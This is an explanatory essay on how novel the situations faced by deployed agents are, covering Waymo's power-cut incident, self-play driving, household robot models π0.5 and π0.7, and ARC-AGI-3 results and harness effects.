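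Those scores are good evidence of missing behaviour. The planners received the positions of surrounding objects directly, so a failure to detect traffic cones could not explain the results. A human had driven every route without incident, and the team kept only scenes in which replaying that drive scored above 90. Even the best planner therefore had an average regret of more than 30 points. The planners commonly failed to make the lane changes that the temporary layout required. Road works are familiar to human drivers, but they can still be new to a policy that hasn't learned the behaviour they require.

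None of these data sets shows how often its events occur in ordinary driving. Intersections, debris and pedestrians are the largest groups in Waymo's public set, but that reflects what the team looked for and chose to keep. The KITScenes team adjusted its routes to pass through many construction zones. In nuReasoning, experts accepted 81.72% of the difficult-looking clips they reviewed. That figure can't be compared with the 30% that Waymo's reviewers kept, because the two groups judged clips from very different filters. To convert a curated share into a frequency, we need to know how much driving the curators started with and how likely they were to select each kind of event. Waymo's case study reports the amount of driving, but none of these papers gives the selection probabilities.

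### One power cut, thousands of dark traffic lights

The daily estimate for Waymo's fleet is an average, and many events can happen at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that it affected 130,000 customers at one point and that Waymo cars froze mid-ride across the city. Videos showed several stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

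Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But cars sometimes requested a confirmation check before proceeding, and so many requested one at once that a backlog formed. Some of the delays added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and returned them to depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet with information about regional power cuts, so that cars could cross junctions with dark lights more decisively.

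A dark traffic light was rare but not new to each car, which already had a rule for it. The scale of the outage was unfamiliar, and a car could not observe it from a single junction. In contextual MDP terms, every car in the affected area shared the state of the power grid as part of its context. A log of that day contains thousands of dark lights but only one power cut, so an estimate of how well the fleet copes with power cuts should be based on the number of power cuts, as with the household robot's kitchens.

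Treating instances as independent can badly underestimate how many requests for help arrive at once on the worst day. If 1,000 robotaxis each have a 0.3% chance of requesting help in any given minute, and the requests are independent, the operator receives three a minute on average and more than 15 in the same minute less than once a decade. It might reasonably employ enough people to handle 15. But if a power cut prompts a third of the cars to ask for help within a few minutes, the operator receives more than 300 requests. Even thorough testing of each car separately would not reveal this problem.

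Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. When many copies of an agent are deployed, they change the environment each one acts in, and training data from ordinary human traffic may contain few examples of this. But because the cars share software, one update can prepare them all for the next power cut.

### How much of this is reinforcement learning?

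Waymo's account of the power cut does not describe how the company trained its driving software, so the incident is evidence about deployed driving agents in general. Huang and colleagues write that most end-to-end driving systems, which turn sensor data directly into a path, still learn mainly by imitating expert drivers. Developers who use reinforcement learning often add it at a later stage of training.

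Waymo's long-tail benchmark compares a system's planned path with paths that human raters have scored from 0 to 10. Poutine, whose final stage of training was reinforcement learning with the benchmark's own score as the reward, scored 7.99. AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path, scored 7.56, and HMVLM scored 7.74 without reinforcement learning. The three systems also used different training data, which could explain some of the difference in scores. Xu and colleagues attribute Poutine's larger gain to its choice of reward. This seems plausible, but using the benchmark score as the reward also makes a high score less informative.

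*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, is a much purer test of reinforcement learning. Its driving policy learned entirely by self-play, in traffic made up of copies of itself, with no recordings of human driving. The simulator, Gigaflow, ran the policy for 1.6 billion km, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

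All this practice used only eight maps, with 136 km of road in total, which the simulator randomly stretched, sheared and flipped. Up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians shared each simulated world. The same network controlled all of them, but each had its own destination and weights on rewards such as avoiding collisions and stopping at red lights. Some therefore drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. The policy could not observe other road users' goals or reward weights, so it had to learn to cope with unpredictable behaviour.

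Ordinary driving soon dominated the training data, much as it dominates Waymo's logs. The team therefore discarded up to 80% of the samples, dropping those where the chosen action turned out about as well as the policy's value estimate predicted. This concentrated learning on less familiar situations, where the choice of action made a measurable difference.

The researchers then tested the policy on three benchmarks without further training. CARLA uses simulated towns with hand-designed hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax recreate short scenes from real driving logs. The policy beat the best previous specialist on each. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and the researchers judged none to be its fault. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they considered five of the collisions avoidable. Most of the others happened in scenes that began with vehicles or pedestrians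 already overlapping, or followed erratic moves by traffic the benchmark controlled. The researchers made these judgements themselves, but they published videos of every reported infraction.

In a separate long-running simulation, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note for reference that American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison favours the policy because every other road user in the simulation was a copy of it with settings that prioritised safety, and the team had reduced the random noise in the vehicles' movements.

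The policy has no planning or search module. It is a fairly small network, with six million parameters, that maps each observation to an action. Yet it handled unfamiliar maps, unfamiliar driving styles and test scenes in which accidents or closures forced several streams of traffic to merge. Enough varied practice therefore allowed a policy to cope with many new instances without its designers adding a search procedure.

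But the Gigaflow simulator removed much of the novelty that a real car faces. The policy received the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby objects instead of camera images. The simulator represented every static obstacle as a parked vehicle, so a sofa in the road would have appeared as one too. This probably makes generalisation much easier, but a real car would need a perception system that could reliably extract this information from the scene.

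Later work has tried to make training more like driving on real roads. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to camera images. Its most efficient method trains a teacher that is given the location of every object, then trains a camera-based student to imitate it. The student passed one performance threshold in roughly 3,000 times fewer steps than a similar network learning from images by reinforcement learning alone. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trains the policy in a simulator built from the new city's map, so part of the new instance becomes a training instance before the car arrives.

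In self-play, copies of a policy may also settle on conventions that human drivers do not share. To address this, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with a small amount of human driving. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's performance in a different simulator, with the long-term aim of driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. Its policies did not reach Gigaflow's level.

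## What happens when a robot works in a home it has never seen?

Waymo's reviewers kept only about one mile in 3,100 as long-tail driving. For a household robot in a customer's home, by contrast, every instance is new in its layout and objects, because the robot has never encountered that floor plan, those drawer handles or that crockery. If the policy learns nothing after deployment, the home remains outside its training however long the robot works there. The jobs are mostly familiar, though, such as putting dishes in the sink and laundry in the basket, and developers can train for them.

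We would therefore learn very little from counting new instances. Measuring regret against a specialist is more useful, and one 2025 experiment included something close to a specialist for the test homes.

### More homes, same amount of data

The experiment comes from Physical Intelligence, an American robotics start-up. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. The model controls a wheeled robot with two arms, simple grippers and four cameras. It sends target positions to the arms 50 times a second, and no separate software plans their paths or checks for collisions.

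π0.5 learned by imitation, not by reinforcement learning. Its training raised the probability that the network gives to the actions recorded in demonstrations:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(a,\,o,\,\ell) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)\right]$$

Here $o$ is what the robot observes, $\ell$ is the instruction, $a$ is a short sequence of actions, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable parameters. The formula contains no reward, so the results are good evidence of what a learned policy can do in an unfamiliar home but only indirect evidence about agents trained by reward.

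The full model's training data included about 400 hours from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including stationary arms in other homes, laboratory robots, and pictures and text from the web.

To test how the variety of training locations affects performance, the team trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version received the same number of unique samples. If the samples were spread evenly, the three-location version had about 35 times as much data from each location as the 104-location version. The team then tested every version in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. The tasks were putting dishes in the sink, putting an item in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed. The scores give partial credit. In the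 dish task, for example, the robot earns one point for picking up each of four dishes and another for placing it in the sink.

Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. The model trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control model trained on data from the test rooms themselves, so its regret relative to the control was close to zero.

This is probably the best evidence that a new home can stop posing a special difficulty, but all four tasks were in the training data, and a company's mock rooms may resemble one another more than strangers' homes do. The control may also have fallen well short of the best possible policy. More than 104 homes contributed data, because every version had first trained on data from the other robots, including the stationary arms. Leaving out all those other sources made performance significantly worse, even for a model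 trained in the test rooms.

The team also took the finished π0.5 to three real homes and ran ten trials of each task there. Most tasks took two to five minutes. The robot succeeded consistently, and its scores were similar to those in the mock rooms. These trials show that π0.5 can work in a home it has never seen, but three homes are too few to show how often it would, however many trials the team ran in each. Even if the robot would fail completely in 60% of all homes, three homes chosen at random would include none of those about 6% of the time.

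### New rooms and new objects

Unfamiliar objects were harder for the robot than unfamiliar rooms. In a separate test, Black and colleagues put five objects on a kitchen counter and told the robot to move one of them into a drawer or the sink. They placed the right object further away than the others, so a robot that could not understand the instruction would choose correctly only about 20% of the time. Some objects were new examples of familiar categories, such as scissors, tongs and bowls. Others belonged to categories absent from the robot training data, such as funnels, pill bottles and safety goggles. The robot did better with both groups when it had trained in more locations, but it improved more slowly on the unseen categories.

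Removing the web data made no significant difference to performance on the four household tasks, but it made the robot significantly worse with unseen categories of object. Black and colleagues conjecture that the web data taught the network what a wide range of objects are. This is plausible, since captions and photographs contain no gripper movements. If it's right, part of the difficulty was recognising which object was the funnel, and the robot already had a grasp that would work.

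### A new robot and a new appliance

Physical Intelligence released a successor in April 2026. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues set out to test it on tasks that nobody had demonstrated. π0.7 also learns by imitation, but from a much more mixed collection of data that includes failed attempts and runs by earlier policies, some of which had been improved by reinforcement learning. Labels record each episode's speed and quality and whether the robot made a mistake. When operators use the model, they request high quality and no mistakes. They can also give it a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which a separate image generator produces from the current view and the instruction.

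Success rates were often above 90% for tasks seen in training, but between 60% and 80% for unseen tasks or familiar tasks on a robot that had never done them. This kind of novelty therefore at least doubled the failure rate.

The most carefully measured case is folding a T-shirt. All the folding data came from other robots, mostly a small one with two light arms. The team then tested π0.7 on folding shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer, much heavier and harder to control precisely. With the generated pictures, it succeeded in 80% of trials and scored 85.6% of the available points. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, none of whom had folded a shirt with these arms before, did the same task by remote control, three times each and without practice. They succeeded in 80.6% of trials and scored 90.9% of the points.

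With only about 30 human trials, the operators' true success rate could be from roughly 63% to 90%, so the near-perfect match is partly luck. When folding on the small robot, people usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 instead grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better, so it was not replaying a recorded movement. The training data did include the UR5e doing other jobs, such as putting a pouch into a backpack, so this was a new combination of a familiar robot and a familiar task.

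π0.7 also completed some short tasks without any demonstrations of them, including pressing down the plunger of a French press and wiping a pair of headphones, but it did not complete longer ones. When the team asked it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it did only part of the job, after a few false starts. It did much better when a person coached it with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". Ai and colleagues give no success rate for uncoached attempts, so it is hard to say how much the coaching helped.

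They then used records of the coaching to train a second policy that issues the step-by-step instructions. This policy and π0.7 together roughly matched the results of live coaching on five tasks, with no new demonstrations of movements. By then, though, the training data included the order of the steps, which a person had worked out in the first successful attempts while the robot supplied the movements.

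### Recombination or recall?

The dispute about how new these tasks were centred on the air fryer. In its blog post *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence says that it searched its training data at length for anything similar. It found two of its own episodes in which a robot pushes an air fryer's basket closed, and some material in DROID, a public collection of robot demonstrations. The company considers these episodes quite different from what its robot did and concludes that π0.7 combined pieces of what it had learned.

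The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes how different the test task is from the training data. In the DROID clip, a robot arm opens the drawer of an air fryer and puts a bottle inside. The test task is nearly the same, but with a sweet potato instead of a bottle. The article compares the problem to data contamination in language models, where a model may do well on a test because its training data included something similar.

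Ai and colleagues concede much of this. They write that in a data set this large and varied, it is hard in practice to tell which tasks are truly unseen, and that the model may mostly be "remixing" skills from other situations. They consider remixing the essence of the ability they are claiming, and add that a customer benefits equally either way.

Whether π0.7 relied on the DROID clip or combined skills learned from other tasks matters for predicting what the robot will do next. If it relied on the clip, it should do much worse with an appliance that appears in no clip. Retraining the model without the air-fryer episodes would test this directly, although the model may also have learned about air fryers from the web. In a coarser experiment reported in the paper, the team trained one model without the fifth of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth.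 The first model did significantly worse on unseen short tasks. Varied data therefore helps with new tasks, but the experiment doesn't show whether it helps the model combine skills or just gives it more near matches to draw on.

The air fryer task was at least partly familiar to the model on either reading. It was a new combination of familiar parts if the company is right, or closer to a new example of something the model had already seen on another robot if The Decoder is right.

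### Practising with rewards

Reinforcement learning can continue a robot's training after imitation learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) had π0.5 practise in simulated homes. Each task instance was to grasp and lift one object in one scene, such as a fork in a particular kitchen. The team trained on between 1 and 144 instances, and the largest set had 12 objects in 12 scenes each. Before practice, π0.5 succeeded on about 30% of the instances.

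They compared three ways of learning from the same kind of practice. One imitates the robot's own successful attempts and ignores the rest. The others both train a critic, a network $Q(s,a,c)$ that estimates the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ on instance $c$. In best-of-N sampling, the policy itself stays as it was. It proposes $N = 32$ candidate actions $a^1, \dots, a^N$ at each decision, and the robot carries out the one with the highest estimate:

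$$i^* = \arg\max_{i}\; Q(s, a^i, c)$$

This is a simple form of search at run time. The remaining method, OGPO (off-policy generative policy optimisation), uses the critic only during training. It adjusts the policy until the policy produces highly rated actions, so the robot does not need to compare actions at run time.

All three methods improved performance on the instances used for practice. With several training instances, best-of-N sampling beat imitation of successes by 15 to 21 percentage points, and OGPO beat it by 43 to 50. After practice on a single instance, the policies improved at most modestly on unseen scenes and got worse on unseen objects. As the number of training instances grew, the two methods with a critic began to improve performance on instances not used for practice. The largest gains over the original π0.5 were 58 points in unseen scenes with familiar objects and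 39 points with unseen objects.

A new scene mostly changes what the robot sees, whereas a new object often requires a different grasp. Korniak and colleagues separated these effects by having the robot practice with either one object in more scenes or more objects in one scene each. Practice with more objects raised performance above the starting level on unseen objects and unseen scenes. Practice with one object in 16 scenes hardly helped with unseen objects.

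It helped if the unseen object resembled a familiar one. Practice with spatulas transferred better to knives than practice with boxes did, but only for the methods that used a critic.

OGPO did better than best-of-N sampling overall, so in this experiment training could build most of the advantage of comparing candidates into the policy beforehand. The exception was wine bottles. After training on 144 instances, none involving a wine bottle, OGPO succeeded on 12% of attempts to lift one, well below the original policy, while best-of-N sampling succeeded on 44%. Korniak and colleagues suggest that changing the policy can damage its handling of objects far from the training set, while using a critic only to rank candidates leaves the original abilities intact. This result favours search on unfamiliar instances, but it comes from one object out of six, and the largest training set included somewhat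 similar shapes such as soap dispensers.

The study was also limited to simulation, and the team chose tasks that π0.5 could already do some of the time. In LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks whose instances differ much more from one another, the same pattern appeared only as differences in forgetting. The gains on unseen instances therefore seem to require training and test instances to be similar.

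### Learning after delivery

The amount of practice needed is also an obstacle. Training on the largest set, which had 144 instances, took 20 attempts at each instance in each of 10 rounds, or 28,800 attempts in total. At one minute per attempt, one real robot would need 20 days without a break, and a fleet of 96 would need five hours.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of that size learning from its own work. The robots begin with a policy trained on human demonstrations and corrections. People then mark each attempt at a task as a success or a failure, and all the robots' attempts help train one shared policy. Only the successful attempts provide actions to imitate. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end of the attempt, looks for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot, and gives those moments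 more weight in training. The update is therefore also a form of imitation, although the robots generate the examples and a reward-like label selects them.

The researchers tested the policies on five tasks, with 120 trials per task split between two robots that had contributed no training data. Success rates ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%. On packaging a phone, which has several stages, learning with 96 robots raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%, cutting failures from 25 to 2.

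These rates are higher than any of the unseen-task results above, but the test used unseen robots, not unseen homes. The policy evidently handles the slight differences in joints and cameras between robots of the same design. The update also closely resembles training a policy to imitate its own successes, the method that generalised least in the simulated homes. A fleet trained this way may be less reliable with a new kind of object.

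A shared policy could still reduce how often household robots meet something new. If one robot learns to open an awkward drawer, the next customer with the same drawer gets a robot that has, in effect, already practised on it. But some robot has to succeed first, because the system can't retrieve anything useful for a failure unless a similar attempt has succeeded. Somebody also has to label the attempts and put everything back after each one. Operators did both in the experiment, but customers might not.

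### How household robots fail

Black and colleagues list mistakes that π0.5 kept making, with quite different causes. It had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and some cabinets were physically hard for the robot to open. When it wiped up a spill, its own arm could block the camera's view of what was left. It also strayed from the task, opening and closing the same drawer several times while putting things away.

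A robot can also fail when the room looks familiar but the request is unusual. If robots always did the same thing in a given scene during training, a policy can learn to ignore the instruction and repeat the usual action. Ai and colleagues tested this by reversing familiar jobs. In one test, the robot had to put the rubbish in the bin for dirty dishes and the dishes in the rubbish bin. In another, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when all the training data showed food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. The company's earlier models struggled with both. π0.7 did much better, but it needed the generated pictures of the desired result to succeed on the microwave task.

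As with the reversed tap, the camera images don't show the change in advance, but here a person tells the robot about it. The robot has difficulty acting on the instruction.

Searching through possible actions would probably help with only some of these failures. A robot facing a strange handle might find a workable grasp by comparing several, provided its policy can propose one. Comparing actions won't help if a cabinet is too stiff for the robot's arms to open. To wipe up a hidden spill, the robot has to move its arm and look again, or remember what was there before. A robot that keeps reopening a drawer may mainly need a record of what it has already done. π0.7 has a short memory of up to six earlier camera frames, taken a second apart. With the reversed jobs, search would help only if the robot judged its options by the new request, because a critic that had learned the old habit would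 rank the wrong action first.

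## How new are the tasks given to software and game-playing agents?

Household robots mostly do familiar jobs in rooms they haven't seen before. For software agents, such as a language model that edits code or operates a web browser, the job varies too. Users can ask for almost anything, and the files and web pages the agent works with keep changing.

### Searches nobody has made before

In 2007, Google's vice-president of engineering, Udi Manber, said that 20–25% of the day's queries were ones Google had never seen, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *A Quarter of Google Searches Are Never Seen Before* (2007). The same outlet's *Not New* (2022) dates a lower figure, 15%, to 2013 and reports that Google repeated it several times up to 2022. More recently, John Mueller of Google told an event in New York that the share was still about 15%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google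 Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search*. He had thought language models might raise the share, but they had not. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year*, so 15% is about 2 billion new searches a day.

If Google checks each day's searches against its entire log, the 15% that are new directly measure the missing mass that the Good-Turing formula estimates. If the distribution of searches were fixed, this share would fall as the log grew. The log has grown by more than a trillion searches a year since 2013, but the share hasn't changed. Mueller says this is because life isn't static, so people keep looking for new things. A distribution with a very heavy tail would also make the share fall more slowly. If Google compares each day's searches with only a limited period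 of its history, that alone could keep the share steady.

In the reported remarks, Mueller doesn't explain how Google decides whether two queries are the same. If Google matches exact strings, "flihgts to boston on sunday" may well count as new, though a search engine should treat it like the correct spelling. The 15% therefore probably measures new wording, and the share of searches that need a new kind of response is presumably much smaller.

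The wording of a request is an even worse guide to novelty for agents. Thousands of programmers might type "fix the failing test", each with a different program and a different fault, so a familiar request can be a new task instance. A long request in words nobody has used before may need an edit that the model made many times in training. Outsiders can't measure how often deployed agents meet new instances, because that requires comparing the agents' tasks with the ones they trained on, and developers of the leading models keep most of their training tasks private.

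### Games written to be new

Outsiders can instead write tasks that are unlikely to be in anyone's training data. The ARC Prize Foundation has done this with ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks designed by the AI researcher François Chollet. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

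Keeping the test puzzles secret was not enough. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train on the successful reasoning and repeat this millions of times. The secret puzzles then fall well within the training distribution, even though they were never in the training sample. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation says this has probably happened, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it quotes reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's own number codes for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt did not include them.

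The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaces the static puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or what counts as winning. Language models are told little more than that they are playing a game and should win. The first level of each game serves as an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games use no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and characters that pursue goals.

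The designers tried to make each game unlike existing video games and unlike the others in the set. As a check, they asked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too alike. This check compares what the player has to do and ignores how the screen looks, so it comes close to measuring whether a game needs new behaviour. But it catches only near-duplicates. If each game has a 100-line solution, the pair fails only when a single program of 100 lines or fewer solves both. Two games whose solutions share 80 lines would need about 120 lines together and would pass.

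Twenty-five of the 135 games are public. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. It made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public set should help less.

### Scoring against people

The benchmark scores how few actions an agent needs, including those it spends working out the rules. If a fairly good human player finished a level in $h$ actions and the agent took $a$, the agent's score for the level is

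$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a small bonus for beating the human. An agent that takes twice as many actions gets 25%. Testing stops at five times the human count, where the score would be 4%. Later levels weigh more: in a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15. An agent that finishes only the first three levels, each with twice the human's actions, therefore scores $\frac{1+2+3}{15} \times 25\% = 10\%$.

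The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

The benchmark counts only moves in the game as actions. A model can reason for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score, so the benchmark favours agents that compare options before acting. This makes it a much more favourable test of the claim that novelty requires search than driving or cooking, where conditions change while the agent reasons.

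### From half a percent to 100%

Scores rose enormously within eight months. The table gives selected results, those up to September on the semi-private games.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | What the model keeps between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Its written replies |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Its written replies |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Its written replies |
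| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Its written notes |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Its hidden reasoning, with long histories condensed |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Not reported |

According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the best system in an earlier preview of the benchmark was StochasticGoose, an image-processing network trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 12.58%. The preview used a different selection of games, so this score can't be compared with the language models' scores at launch.

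The last row is the least certain. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) dates the model's launch to 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (TecStudio, 2026) reports that ARC Prize confirmed the perfect score, but it does not give the testing conditions, which greatly affected the score of OpenAI's previous model.

### Two scores on one day

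A harness is the software that connects a model to a game. It sends the model each screen, returns the model's action to the game, and controls what the model remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the history when it grows too long (compaction).

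In July, OpenAI had reported that in the usual setup, the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

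As with the two identical-looking taps, an agent without a memory can't work out the hidden rules, so a low score in the old harness is weaker evidence about novelty than it seems. ARC Prize still thinks that a future general intelligence should manage with its own notes, which is reasonable to test. Scores from different harnesses shouldn't be compared directly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports put Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In the same harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

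Astra also did well in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", scoring 96.7%, compared with 35.2% in the Standard harness at the same setting. Most of that gain presumably came from how the adapter handled the history, since there was little or no hidden reasoning to preserve. The run cost $23,457, more than the $17,332 at maximum effort, so the model was still doing a great deal of computation, perhaps in its visible replies, and the result doesn't show that it was playing by reflex.

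A harness can also contain knowledge of the games. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Strands Agents, whose software includes a harness, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% officially. The company measured the higher score itself, presumably on the public games, since *Schema* (2026) notes that the other sets are not available for general academic use.

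### What made the games hard?

Part of the difficulty may have been reading the screen. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as text, with short strings in place of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.40% on the semi-private games at launch, completed every level of all five, and people no longer needed fewer steps. The text versions are not exact copies, because some of the original puzzles depend on spatial layout, and the public games are easier than the semi-private ones. Even so, a model that fails on a grid but succeeds on a string probably had more trouble reading the grid than with the unfamiliar rules.

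The foundation argues that perception was not the limit, because Opus 4.6 could hardly have reached 97.1% with a hand-built strategy if it had been unable to read the frames. The two findings could both be right if a good strategy makes up for weak spatial reasoning. Either way, the novelty of the games was not the only thing that separated these models from the human testers.

By September, Astra had mostly overcome the difficulty. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. An agent can't be this efficient by choosing actions at random. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote compact notes in an improvised algebra, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make, in order.

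In a further test, a third harness let Astra run code, and Astra wrote search algorithms and planners for particular games. For a maze with guards, it began with a program to find routes, added rules for combat, then modelled the moving patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. This is literally search at run time, in a game Astra had not been given before. The search ran in ordinary code that the model had written, so the test doesn't show that training put a search procedure inside the network. It also doesn't show that search was necessary, because the adapter run scored 99.9% without that code, though reasoning in text can itself be a form of search.

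Astra may also have practised on similar games. The foundation tries to discount systems prepared specially for ARC-AGI-3, but it can't inspect a company's training data, and by September companies had had five months to build imitations of the 25 public games. The games are also deterministic, with fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize stresses. Once an agent has worked out the rules, it can predict the result of any plan exactly, which is seldom possible in driving or housework.

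### A commercial game released after training

OpenAI also points to a test by the business professor Ethan Mollick, who showed GPT-5.6 Sol completing a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

OpenAI doesn't report the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. The game is also a sequel to *Slay the Spire*, which GPT-5.6 Sol had already beaten. Commercial games normally include written explanations, which ARC-AGI-3 never provides. The model was therefore probably playing a new example of a familiar kind of game, and could read what each part of it did.

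### When training narrows the options

Reinforcement learning can make an agent worse at finding solutions in unfamiliar environments. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on three puzzles: Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets; FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes; and Sudoku.

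They measured how unfamiliar each environment was by its perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the text describing a state:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads. A Sokoban square can hold one of seven symbols, so guessing evenly among them gives a perplexity of 7. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 163.9 on Sokoban. Its perplexity was below 12 on two environments described in ordinary English, a household text game and a simulated shop.

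This perplexity reflects unfamiliar notation more than an unfamiliar game. When the researchers added the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets in words, perplexity on Sokoban fell to 19.6, though the puzzle was unchanged. The model had very likely read about Sokoban before, but had seldom seen it written as rows of punctuation marks.

They then compared success on a single attempt with the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, a measure of how wide a range of solutions the model can find. The table gives both as percentages, before and after standard reinforcement learning.

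| Model | Sokoban, one attempt | Sokoban, eight attempts | FrozenLake, one attempt | FrozenLake, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5.5 → 16.9 | 25.8 → 35.9 | 8.1 → 22.8 | 32.8 → 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.3 → 25.6 | 47.3 → 34.0 | 17.2 → 22.1 | 49.2 → 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.5 → 31.4 | 35.9 → 35.5 | 6.9 → 7.6 | 26.9 → 16.0 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 8.3 → 21.2 | 33.2 → 39.8 | 10.2 → 10.8 | 41.0 → 24.6 |

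The single-attempt success rate rose in every case. On FrozenLake, the eight-attempt success rate fell for all four models, which Chen and colleagues call exploration collapse. On Sokoban, the eight-attempt rate fell clearly for one model, barely changed for another and rose for two. On Sudoku, the models hardly ever succeeded before or after training, so there was little reward to learn from. In the two environments described in English, both rates rose.

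Training reduced the benefit of extra attempts most clearly in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Before training, seven extra attempts at Sokoban added 31 percentage points to its success rate. Afterwards they added about 8, because its attempts had become much more alike. This makes search less useful, since it can choose only among the candidates that the policy generates.

The researchers addressed this by teaching the model how the environment works before starting reinforcement learning. The model played the game, then trained on records of its play in which the simulator had corrected its descriptions of the current state and its predictions of the next one. After reinforcement learning, the same model reached 59.8% on Sokoban with one attempt and 69.5% with eight, and 70.9% and 75.0% on FrozenLake. The improvement disappeared when the researchers hid the state descriptions and predictions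 during the stage before reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues describe the learned predictions as a better starting point for training, and do not use them as a simulator for planning at run time. So a world model can help an agent in an unfamiliar environment without a separate search procedure. But it did not help with a different game. After training on Sokoban, the model succeeded on 15.9% of single attempts at FrozenLake, compared with 17.2% for the untrained model.

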